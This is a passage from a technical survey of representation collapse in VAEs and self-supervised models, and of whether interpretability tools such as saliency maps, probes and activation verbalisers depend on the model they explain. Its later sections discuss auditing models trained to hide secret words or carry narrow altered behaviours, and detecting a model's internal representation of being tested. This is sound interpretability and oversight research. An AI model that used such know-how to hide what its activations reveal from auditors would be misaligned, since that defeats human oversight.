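Collapse doesn't require a powerful decoder. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, analysed VAEs in which both networks are linear. The decoder multiplies the code by a matrix, then treats any remaining variation in the data as noise with variance s². Suppose the data have variance λ along one of their main directions. At the best solution, the code dimension for that direction carries

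½ ln(λ/s²)

nats of information if λ is larger than s², and collapses otherwise. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) If λ is 4, the dimension carries 0.69 nats when the noise variance is 1, 0.14 nats when it is 3, and nothing when it is 4 or more.

Lucas and colleagues proved that a linear VAE's objective has no local maxima beyond those of the data's likelihood, which counts against the KL penalty that many researchers had blamed for collapse. If the noise variance is fixed too high, the likelihood itself is highest when the model treats real variation as noise.

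They also trained non-linear VAEs with 200 code dimensions on images of handwritten digits. They counted a dimension as collapsed if its KL divergence was below 0.01 for at least 99% of the images.

| Noise variance | Score (higher is better) | Collapsed dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10 | −1,450 | 90% |
| Fixed at 1 | −1,022 | 27% |
| Fixed at 0.1 | −3,697 | 3% |
| Learned, starting from 10 | −1,022 | 74% |
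| Learned, starting from 1 | −1,011 | 48% |
| Learned, starting from 0.01 | −1,031 | 23% |

Two of these settings score −1,022, but 27% of the dimensions collapsed in one and 74% in the other. In the setting with the best score, nearly half the dimensions collapsed. A code with 200 dimensions may be larger than the data require, so some collapsed dimensions are not necessarily a fault.

Li and colleagues extend the analysis to non-linear networks. Their rule predicts that the whole code collapses when the noise variance exceeds the variance of the data along their most variable direction. On artificial data, the KL divergence reached zero at the predicted point. The rule is approximate because it comes from studying small departures from the collapsed solution. For example, if 99% of the data points are at 0 and 1% at 10, their variance is 0.99. With a noise variance of 1.2, the rule predicts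 collapse, but a code that marks the rare points would more than halve the average loss.

### When the likelihood doesn't depend on the code

Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, prove that the posterior collapses if and only if p(x|z) is the same for every z. The posterior here is p(z|x), the distribution of codes that could have produced x according to the decoder. The proof follows from Bayes' rule:

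p(z|x) ∝ p(z) × p(x|z).

The posterior equals the prior if and only if the last factor doesn't vary with z.

One example has two well-separated clusters of data and a code that can be 1 or 2. In one solution, each code value generates one cluster. In another, both code values generate the same mixture of the two clusters, so the code has no effect. Both solutions give the data exactly the same likelihood, so the likelihood can't be used to determine which one training produced.

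Wang and colleagues conclude that collapse comes mainly from the model and the data rather than from training. This seems too strong, since He and colleagues prevented collapse by changing only the training procedure. Wang and colleagues' theorem describes the collapsed state well, but doesn't explain why training reaches it. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) also treats collapse as a property of the model, and uses the name "latent variable collapse" instead.

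Wang and colleagues address posterior collapse with a decoder that must give a different distribution for every latent code. This rules out exact collapse, but the distributions could still differ too little to matter.

### Measuring the use of each dimension

For a normal distribution, the KL divergence of one code dimension from the prior is

½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1).

If a dimension's posterior has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.995, its KL divergence from the standard normal prior is about 0.005 nats, so the rule of Lucas and colleagues would count the dimension as collapsed. If the standard deviation is 0.3 and the means vary around zero with a variance of 0.91, the average KL divergence is ½(0.91 + 0.09 − ln 0.09 − 1), or about 1.2 nats.

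Another common measure is the number of active units. It counts a dimension as active if the variance of its mean across the data is above 0.01. One can also estimate the mutual information between the data and the code:

mutual information = average KL − KL(average code distribution ‖ prior).

The average code distribution is the mixture of the encoder's code distributions for all the data points. The table shows the three measures for five hypothetical dimensions.

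| Encoder's output | Average KL | Variance of the mean | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.1 for every input, standard deviation 0.995 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean 0.1 for half the inputs and −0.1 for the rest, standard deviation 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Normally distributed means with variance 0.91, standard deviation 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.91 | 1.20 |
| Mean 3 for every input, standard deviation 1 | 4.50 | 0 | 0 |
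| Mean 0 for every input, standard deviation 0.3 for half the inputs and 1 for the rest | 0.37 | 0 | 0.21 |

The dimension with a mean of 3 has the largest KL divergence but carries no information, because the encoder returns the same distribution for every input. He et al. saw something similar in practice when they introduced the penalty gradually. The KL divergence rose early in training while the mutual information stayed low.

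*RST* (2026) notes that full collapse requires both the mean and the standard deviation of a dimension to be independent of the input. The count of active units misses a dimension whose mean is always 0 but whose standard deviation depends on the input. A constant standard deviation is not evidence of collapse if the mean still varies.

Mutual information gives the right answer in all five cases, but it is harder to estimate. A common method approximates the average code distribution from a sample of N inputs, and its estimate can't exceed ln N. He and colleagues tried four reduced weights for the KL penalty on a set of handwritten characters. The average KL divergence ranged from 10 to 70 nats, but every estimate of mutual information was between 3.84 and 3.93. The estimates may have reached such a limit, in which case the codes carried more information than reported.

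### Testing the decoder

All three measures use only the encoder's output, so they can't show whether the decoder uses the code. A shuffle test can show this by shuffling the latent codes across examples and measuring how much the average log p(x|z) drops. Shuffling only one dimension tests that dimension. Under teacher forcing, the score may drop only slightly even if the decoder uses the code, so it also helps to have the decoder generate whole outputs from different codes and check whether they differ as they should.

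*λ-VAE* (Demisse, 2026) compares an ordinary VAE with a modified one, both with decoders that predict images one pixel at a time. Their errors were similar, at 3.518 bits per dimension for the ordinary VAE and 3.494 for the modified one. But 378 of the 512 code dimensions had collapsed in the ordinary VAE, compared with none in the modified one. When the decoders had to generate images without the correct preceding pixels, the ordinary VAE lost details of the original images that the modified one kept.

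Demisse also measured how strongly log p(x|z) changes when a code dimension changes slightly. The total was 12.1 for the ordinary VAE and 75.0 for the modified one. This tests the decoder directly, but the result depends on the scale of the code, so it doesn't measure an amount of information. The modified VAE also adds less noise to the code than its KL penalty assumes, which may inflate its score.

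Preventing collapse can also make a model worse at generating new data. On handwritten characters, the strongest version of Demisse's method kept all 30 dimensions active and reconstructed the data best, but it produced worse new samples than a milder version with 29 active dimensions. The stronger version's codes had drifted from the prior, which is the distribution used to draw codes for new samples.

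### Information in collapsed dimensions

Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics*, compared the count of active units with a measure based on the entropy of each dimension's mean. In 96 of the 180 models they trained on three image datasets, the dimensions split clearly into collapsed and uncollapsed groups. The two measures disagreed on only 52 of the roughly 5,900 dimensions in those 96 models. The gap between the groups was so wide that almost any threshold within it gave the same result, which explains why the arbitrary threshold of 0.01 works well.

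Dimensions often collapsed when the model had more of them than it needed. A VAE with 10 code dimensions used all of them for handwritten digits, while one with 128 used only about 11. Clapham and colleagues also report, as a preliminary observation, that dimensions collapsed when they trained the type of model Wang and colleagues had designed to prevent collapse.

These measures depend on how much a dimension varies, but even very small variation can contain information. Clapham and colleagues trained a VAE with 128 latent dimensions on pictures of three simple shapes, and 118 of the dimensions collapsed. A classifier given only the encoder's means for those 118 dimensions identified the shape 53.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

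The effect was larger in identifiable VAEs, whose encoder and prior also receive a label. On photographs of toys, a classifier that used only the uncollapsed dimensions identified the category 63.8% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 96.7% when the collapsed dimensions were added and every dimension was rescaled to the same variance. Part of this gain is expected, because the encoder received the category as an input. But on the pictures of shapes, where the label was the shape, the collapsed dimensions also raised a classifier's accuracy at identifying size from 41.0% to 51.2%.

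Tests of this kind can find information where there is none. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) shows that several standard measures give inflated scores to random codes when there are many dimensions and few samples. With 1,000 random dimensions and 100 samples, the dimension that best matches any given property would have a correlation with it of roughly √(2 ln 1,000/100), or 0.37. Clapham and colleagues controlled for this by adding random dimensions in place of the collapsed ones. The random dimensions did not improve the classifier, so the information in the collapsed ones seems to be real.

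Above-chance accuracy from the collapsed dimensions probably shouldn't count as evidence against posterior collapse, because the classifiers used the encoder's means, while the decoder receives those means with noise added. In the collapsed dimensions, the average means of different classes were only about 0.01 apart, and the noise had a standard deviation of about 1. A dimension that separates two equally common classes by this much carries about 0.00001 nats of information about the class. When Clapham and colleagues used the noisy codes instead, the accuracy from these dimensions fell to chance.

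Checking the encoder's means for information is also a very lenient test for collapse, and hardly any encoder would fail it. For example, an encoder that divided every pixel of a photograph by a million and returned the results as means would pass because the means preserve the whole photograph, even though almost none of it would survive the noise added during sampling.

The information does matter to someone who uses the means as input for another model. Deleting the identifiable VAE's collapsed dimensions before classifying toys would lower accuracy by 33 points. So a collapsed dimension isn't always safe to discard, even though the decoder can do without it.

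### Collapse in self-supervised learning

Representations can also collapse in models without a decoder. In one kind of self-supervised learning, a network f learns from unlabelled images by giving similar lists of numbers to two altered versions of the same image, such as two different crops. The simplest objective would be to minimise

the average of |f(first version) − f(second version)|².

A network that returns the same list for every image has a loss of exactly 0, so a constant output is a perfect solution.

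*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to prevent representations from collapsing completely. Contrastive methods push the representations of different images apart. Non-contrastive methods add terms to the objective, such as a penalty on dimensions that vary together. Representations can still collapse partially, varying mostly along a few directions.

RankMe estimates the effective number of directions. It starts from a table Z with one row per image and one column per dimension, and computes its singular values s₁, s₂ and so on, which measure how much of the table lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each by their total gives proportions pₖ, which go into the same formula as the Vendi score:

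RankMe = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ).

Four equal singular values give a score of 4. Singular values of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.2, although the table's ordinary rank is 4 in both cases. A constant, non-zero representation scores 1.

Garrido and colleagues tested RankMe on 110 models trained with five methods. Simple classifiers were generally more accurate when they used representations with higher RankMe scores. The researchers also used RankMe to choose training settings without labels. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the resulting accuracy was on average less than half a percentage point below the accuracy from choosing with labels.

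A high RankMe score is necessary for good performance but not sufficient. On a set of car photographs, the model with the highest score was not the most accurate. Garrido and colleagues also advise comparing only models trained with the same method, because rank is not all that affects performance. A network that gave every crop an unrelated random list of numbers would have a very high RankMe score, but its matching loss would also be high, so it is best to check both.

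## Do tools that explain a model depend on the model they explain?

RankMe describes a network's representations as a whole. Other tools try to explain what a network does with a particular input, for example by highlighting part of an image or putting the network's internal state into words. The conditioning input of such a tool is the network being explained, given as either its weights or its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output).

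People usually judge an explanation by whether it fits the input, so a tool can look good without depending on the model. If a classifier recognises birds by the branches they sit on, a saliency map that highlights the bird will still look right.

Ordinary test cases can't show whether a tool's explanations depend on the model. For a fixed model, the text determines the activations, just as the scene determined the instruction in some of the robot data. The conditional mutual information between the explanation and the activations, given the text, is therefore zero for both good and bad tools. A useful test has to change the model or its activations while keeping the text the same.

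### Saliency maps and random weights

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a classifier's trained weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer backwards, and compared the maps before and after. Maps from some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, hardly changed, although the classifier had lost what it had learned.

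An explanation can reflect the input more than the model. For the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, one explanation is the gradient, (w₁, w₂), which changes whenever the weights do. Another common explanation multiplies the gradient by the input, giving (w₁x₁, w₂x₂), which is zero wherever the input is zero. For a white digit on a black background, this map traces the digit whatever the weights are. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows a handwritten 3 that remains visible in such a map even though the network learned from random labels.

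*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradient calculation unmodified do produce different maps when the model's weights are randomized. For one of them, integrated gradients, randomizing only the last layer brought the rank correlation between the old and new maps close to zero.

The choice of images also matters, because a good map and a mere outline may look much the same when the image contains a single object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test: its maps highlighted whichever object determined the network's answer. The two-object design is also more informative than random weights, because it specifies how the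 explanation should change.

Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image model whose maps changed greatly when its weights were random, and takes this as a sign that the model uses the highlighted regions. The test isn't enough to show this, because a tool that highlighted random pixels, with the weights as its random seed, would also pass.

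### Probes and random labels

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. If the probe is accurate, the network may represent parts of speech, or its activations may only identify the word and the probe itself may have learned which words are nouns.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily a probe can memorise tags. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them. Selectivity is the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random ones. The table shows results for ELMo, a language model from 2018, and for an untrained layer on top of ELMo's word embeddings.

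| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | Neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained layer | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

A probe on ELMo's second layer is barely more accurate than one on an untrained layer, but it is much more selective, so it probably relied less on recognising words. Hewitt and Liang also shrank the neural-network probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, which raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

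High accuracy on random tags shows that a probe *could* have memorised the real ones, not that it did. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. The activations also contribute, because they identify the word.

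Newer control tasks test for particular shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will produce a correct answer when transplanted. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising only a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in area under the ROC curve for one language model and 0.263 for another.

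### Feature descriptions for random networks

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a very large set. Researchers have a language model describe each feature based on the texts that activate it most. They then score each description by testing whether a language model can use it to tell which words activate the feature.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) computed these scores for language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with versions with random weights. As a negative control, they ran the trained model on fresh noise in place of each word's embedding. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The gap between trained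 and random weights was wider in the smallest model.

Features in the random networks, though, tended to respond to a single word, such as "trainers" or "tasks", which is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature responded using the entropy of its activation over words. A feature that responds to one word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained networks but tended to stay lower in random ones. The noise control also had high entropy, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of learning. Only the trained network had features that responded to many words and still matched their descriptions.

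A random network may also retain real structure, because each word still has its own embedding and random weights transform these embeddings without necessarily mixing them up. Heap and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may be describing this simple computation accurately. "Responds to the word 'trainers'" can be true of a random network, so a high average score isn't evidence that the network *learned* the feature.

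### Questions that the text already answers

Some newer tools use a second language model, a verbaliser, to describe the activations of a target model or answer questions about them. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether verbalisers answer questions about facts, such as a country's currency, better than a model that receives only the target's input text.

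With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and verbaliser, the trained verbaliser and the text-only model both averaged 0.64. With Ministral 8B, the verbaliser averaged 0.61 and the text-only model 0.68. Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations and answered the questions from the reconstruction. On currencies, this method scored 0.82, compared with 0.78 for the verbaliser using the same layer.

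As with other partial-input baselines, equal scores don't prove that the verbaliser ignored the target's knowledge. The text-only model encodes the same facts as the target, so using either model's knowledge gives the answer "dollar", and the benchmark doesn't distinguish the two cases.

Li and colleagues therefore trained a target on biographies of invented people with invented attributes, which the verbaliser had never seen. The verbaliser scored 0.00 on all six attributes. This was a severe test, since the verbaliser had to produce made-up words it didn't know.

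Li and colleagues also tried the reverse, with a verbaliser that had learned about invented people and a target that hadn't. The verbaliser averaged 0.27, compared with 0.24 when both models had learned about them. They argue that a faithful verbaliser would score 0 with such a target. That is probably too strict, because each attribute had at most ten possible answers and some guesses would be right by chance. But unless the questions were much easier in one test than in the other, the target's knowledge didn't improve the verbaliser's score.

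### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalisers on about a million varied examples, which included predicting nearby text and answering questions about a model's instructions. They then applied each verbaliser to altered copies of its target model. The verbaliser's own weights did not contain what the altered copies had learned, so it couldn't answer from memory.

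Their main experiments don't include a run with the activations removed or shuffled, but some of the tasks limit what the text can contribute. In one task, each of 20 copies of a model had a different secret word that it was supposed to hint at without saying. The prompts didn't mention the word, so someone who saw only the prompts and knew all 20 words would be right 5% of the time. The oracle was right 21% of the time.

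In another task, the prompt gave only the name of an invented person, and the oracle had to state facts that the target had learned about them. Oracles for open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with 5% for the same models without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly. Names didn't predict the answers, and a typical answer applied to only three to five of the 100 people, so giving everyone the same answer would have scored much lower than 35%. This is good evidence that oracles read something from the target, though their answers are often wrong.

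Karvonen and colleagues also gave the oracle the difference between the activations of an altered model and its original on the same prompt. Subtracting removes much of what comes from the text, just as training on pairs of people removed a gene's typical activity in the work of Rastogi and colleagues. The oracle could often identify what the altered model had been trained on, such as risky financial advice. It did this about as well as an existing method.

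Most evaluations lack this protection. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can match a perfect oracle's performance by reconstructing the text and answering from the reconstruction.

### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic uses to audit its models. A verbaliser turns one activation into a short text, and a second model, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, measured by the fraction of variance explained (R-squared), so a verbaliser that always wrote the same text could score at most 0. The paper's method reached 0.6 to 0.8.

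A high score rules out a constant description, but a description that just summarizes the input could still score well. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the target's first layers, so it could recompute the activation almost exactly from the whole input text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on just the last 12 tokens of the text, without a description. It explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for an autoencoder that read activations at 12 positions.

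Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five of their main evaluations. To choose how strongly to feed in the activation, they compared verbalisers trained on correct descriptions with verbalisers trained on randomly reassigned ones. They relied on other tests for the finished verbaliser.

In one test, the verbaliser's description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to rhyme with "rabbit" while writing a couplet. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The model's rhyme changed as intended about half the time, which shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the model. The test is weaker evidence that the verbaliser found the plan in the activation,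 since the verbaliser could have guessed "rabbit" from a line about grabbing a carrot.

Another test changes the activations directly. On six evaluations, the researchers pushed the model's internal state towards or away from a representation of being tested. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned testing more often when the state was pushed towards that representation and less often when it was pushed away, even on evaluations where the model's own answers never mentioned testing. This is close to a swap test, and the verbaliser passed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a state representing an artificial prompt or a benchmark's format would respond in the same way. If so, the descriptions still depend on the activations, but the objection casts doubt on the claim that the model *believes* it is being tested.

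In an auditing exercise, the verbaliser's descriptions sometimes named a fictitious Oxford study that the target model had learned about in training, although the autoencoder's training data never mentioned it. The verbaliser had started as a copy of the altered target, so its own weights also contained information about the study. Giving it activations from an unaltered model on the same prompts would help show whether the name came from those weights or from the target's activations.

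Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify an author's age group, native language or historical period from either the text itself or descriptions of the model's own activations. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording of the question. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a more capable model could get the information from the text. The comparison also favours the descriptions somewhat, because the verbaliser had extra training and the text-only model did not. Training a copy of Qwen to describe the text directly would be a fairer baseline.

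### When the text and the internal state disagree

An explanation that matches the text may still be true of the model, since a model processing a recipe probably represents a recipe. Conversely, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* doesn't count an explanation as false just because it doesn't fit the text, since it might still describe the computation. Only cases where the text and the internal state point to different answers can show which one the explanation came from.

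If a tool's answers depend only on the text, its accuracy is highest when it gives the most common answer for each text, like a robot policy that ignores its instruction. With a single model, each text produces one internal state, so the tool could still reach 100% accuracy. If k models receive the same prompts and each has a different secret, the maximum falls to 1/k. The tool's own weights must not contain the secrets, and swapping the models' activations should swap the answers. Li and colleagues propose a related design that uses questions the target model and the tool answer differently.

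Rewarding explanations for agreeing with the text can make them depend less on the model they explain. Bazzani and Mossing inserted concepts into the model's activations while leaving the text unchanged, then checked whether the explanations mentioned those concepts. When they added a reward for accurate claims about the text and its likely continuation, the explanations became more accurate but mentioned the inserted concepts less often.

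They also built a test from multiple-choice questions in which a mark pointed to a wrong option. Qwen sometimes chose a wrong answer because of the mark and sometimes would have chosen it anyway. The prompts looked alike in both cases, and the researchers matched the questions for difficulty. Scores on this test did not improve after the first 100 of 500 training steps, or with better versions of the autoencoder.

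*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found something similar when predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. None of three activation-based tools improved on a predictor given only the transcript, although such tools helped to audit models with narrow extra training. The autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit changed the behaviour.

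These failures could also occur because the activations don't contain the answer, so a convincing test needs a positive control. Karvonen and colleagues' altered models answered over 80% of open questions about the invented people correctly but were near chance on yes-or-no versions. On a related dataset, linear probes reached only 25%. An oracle that scores 14% may therefore be recovering much of what anyone could read from the activations.
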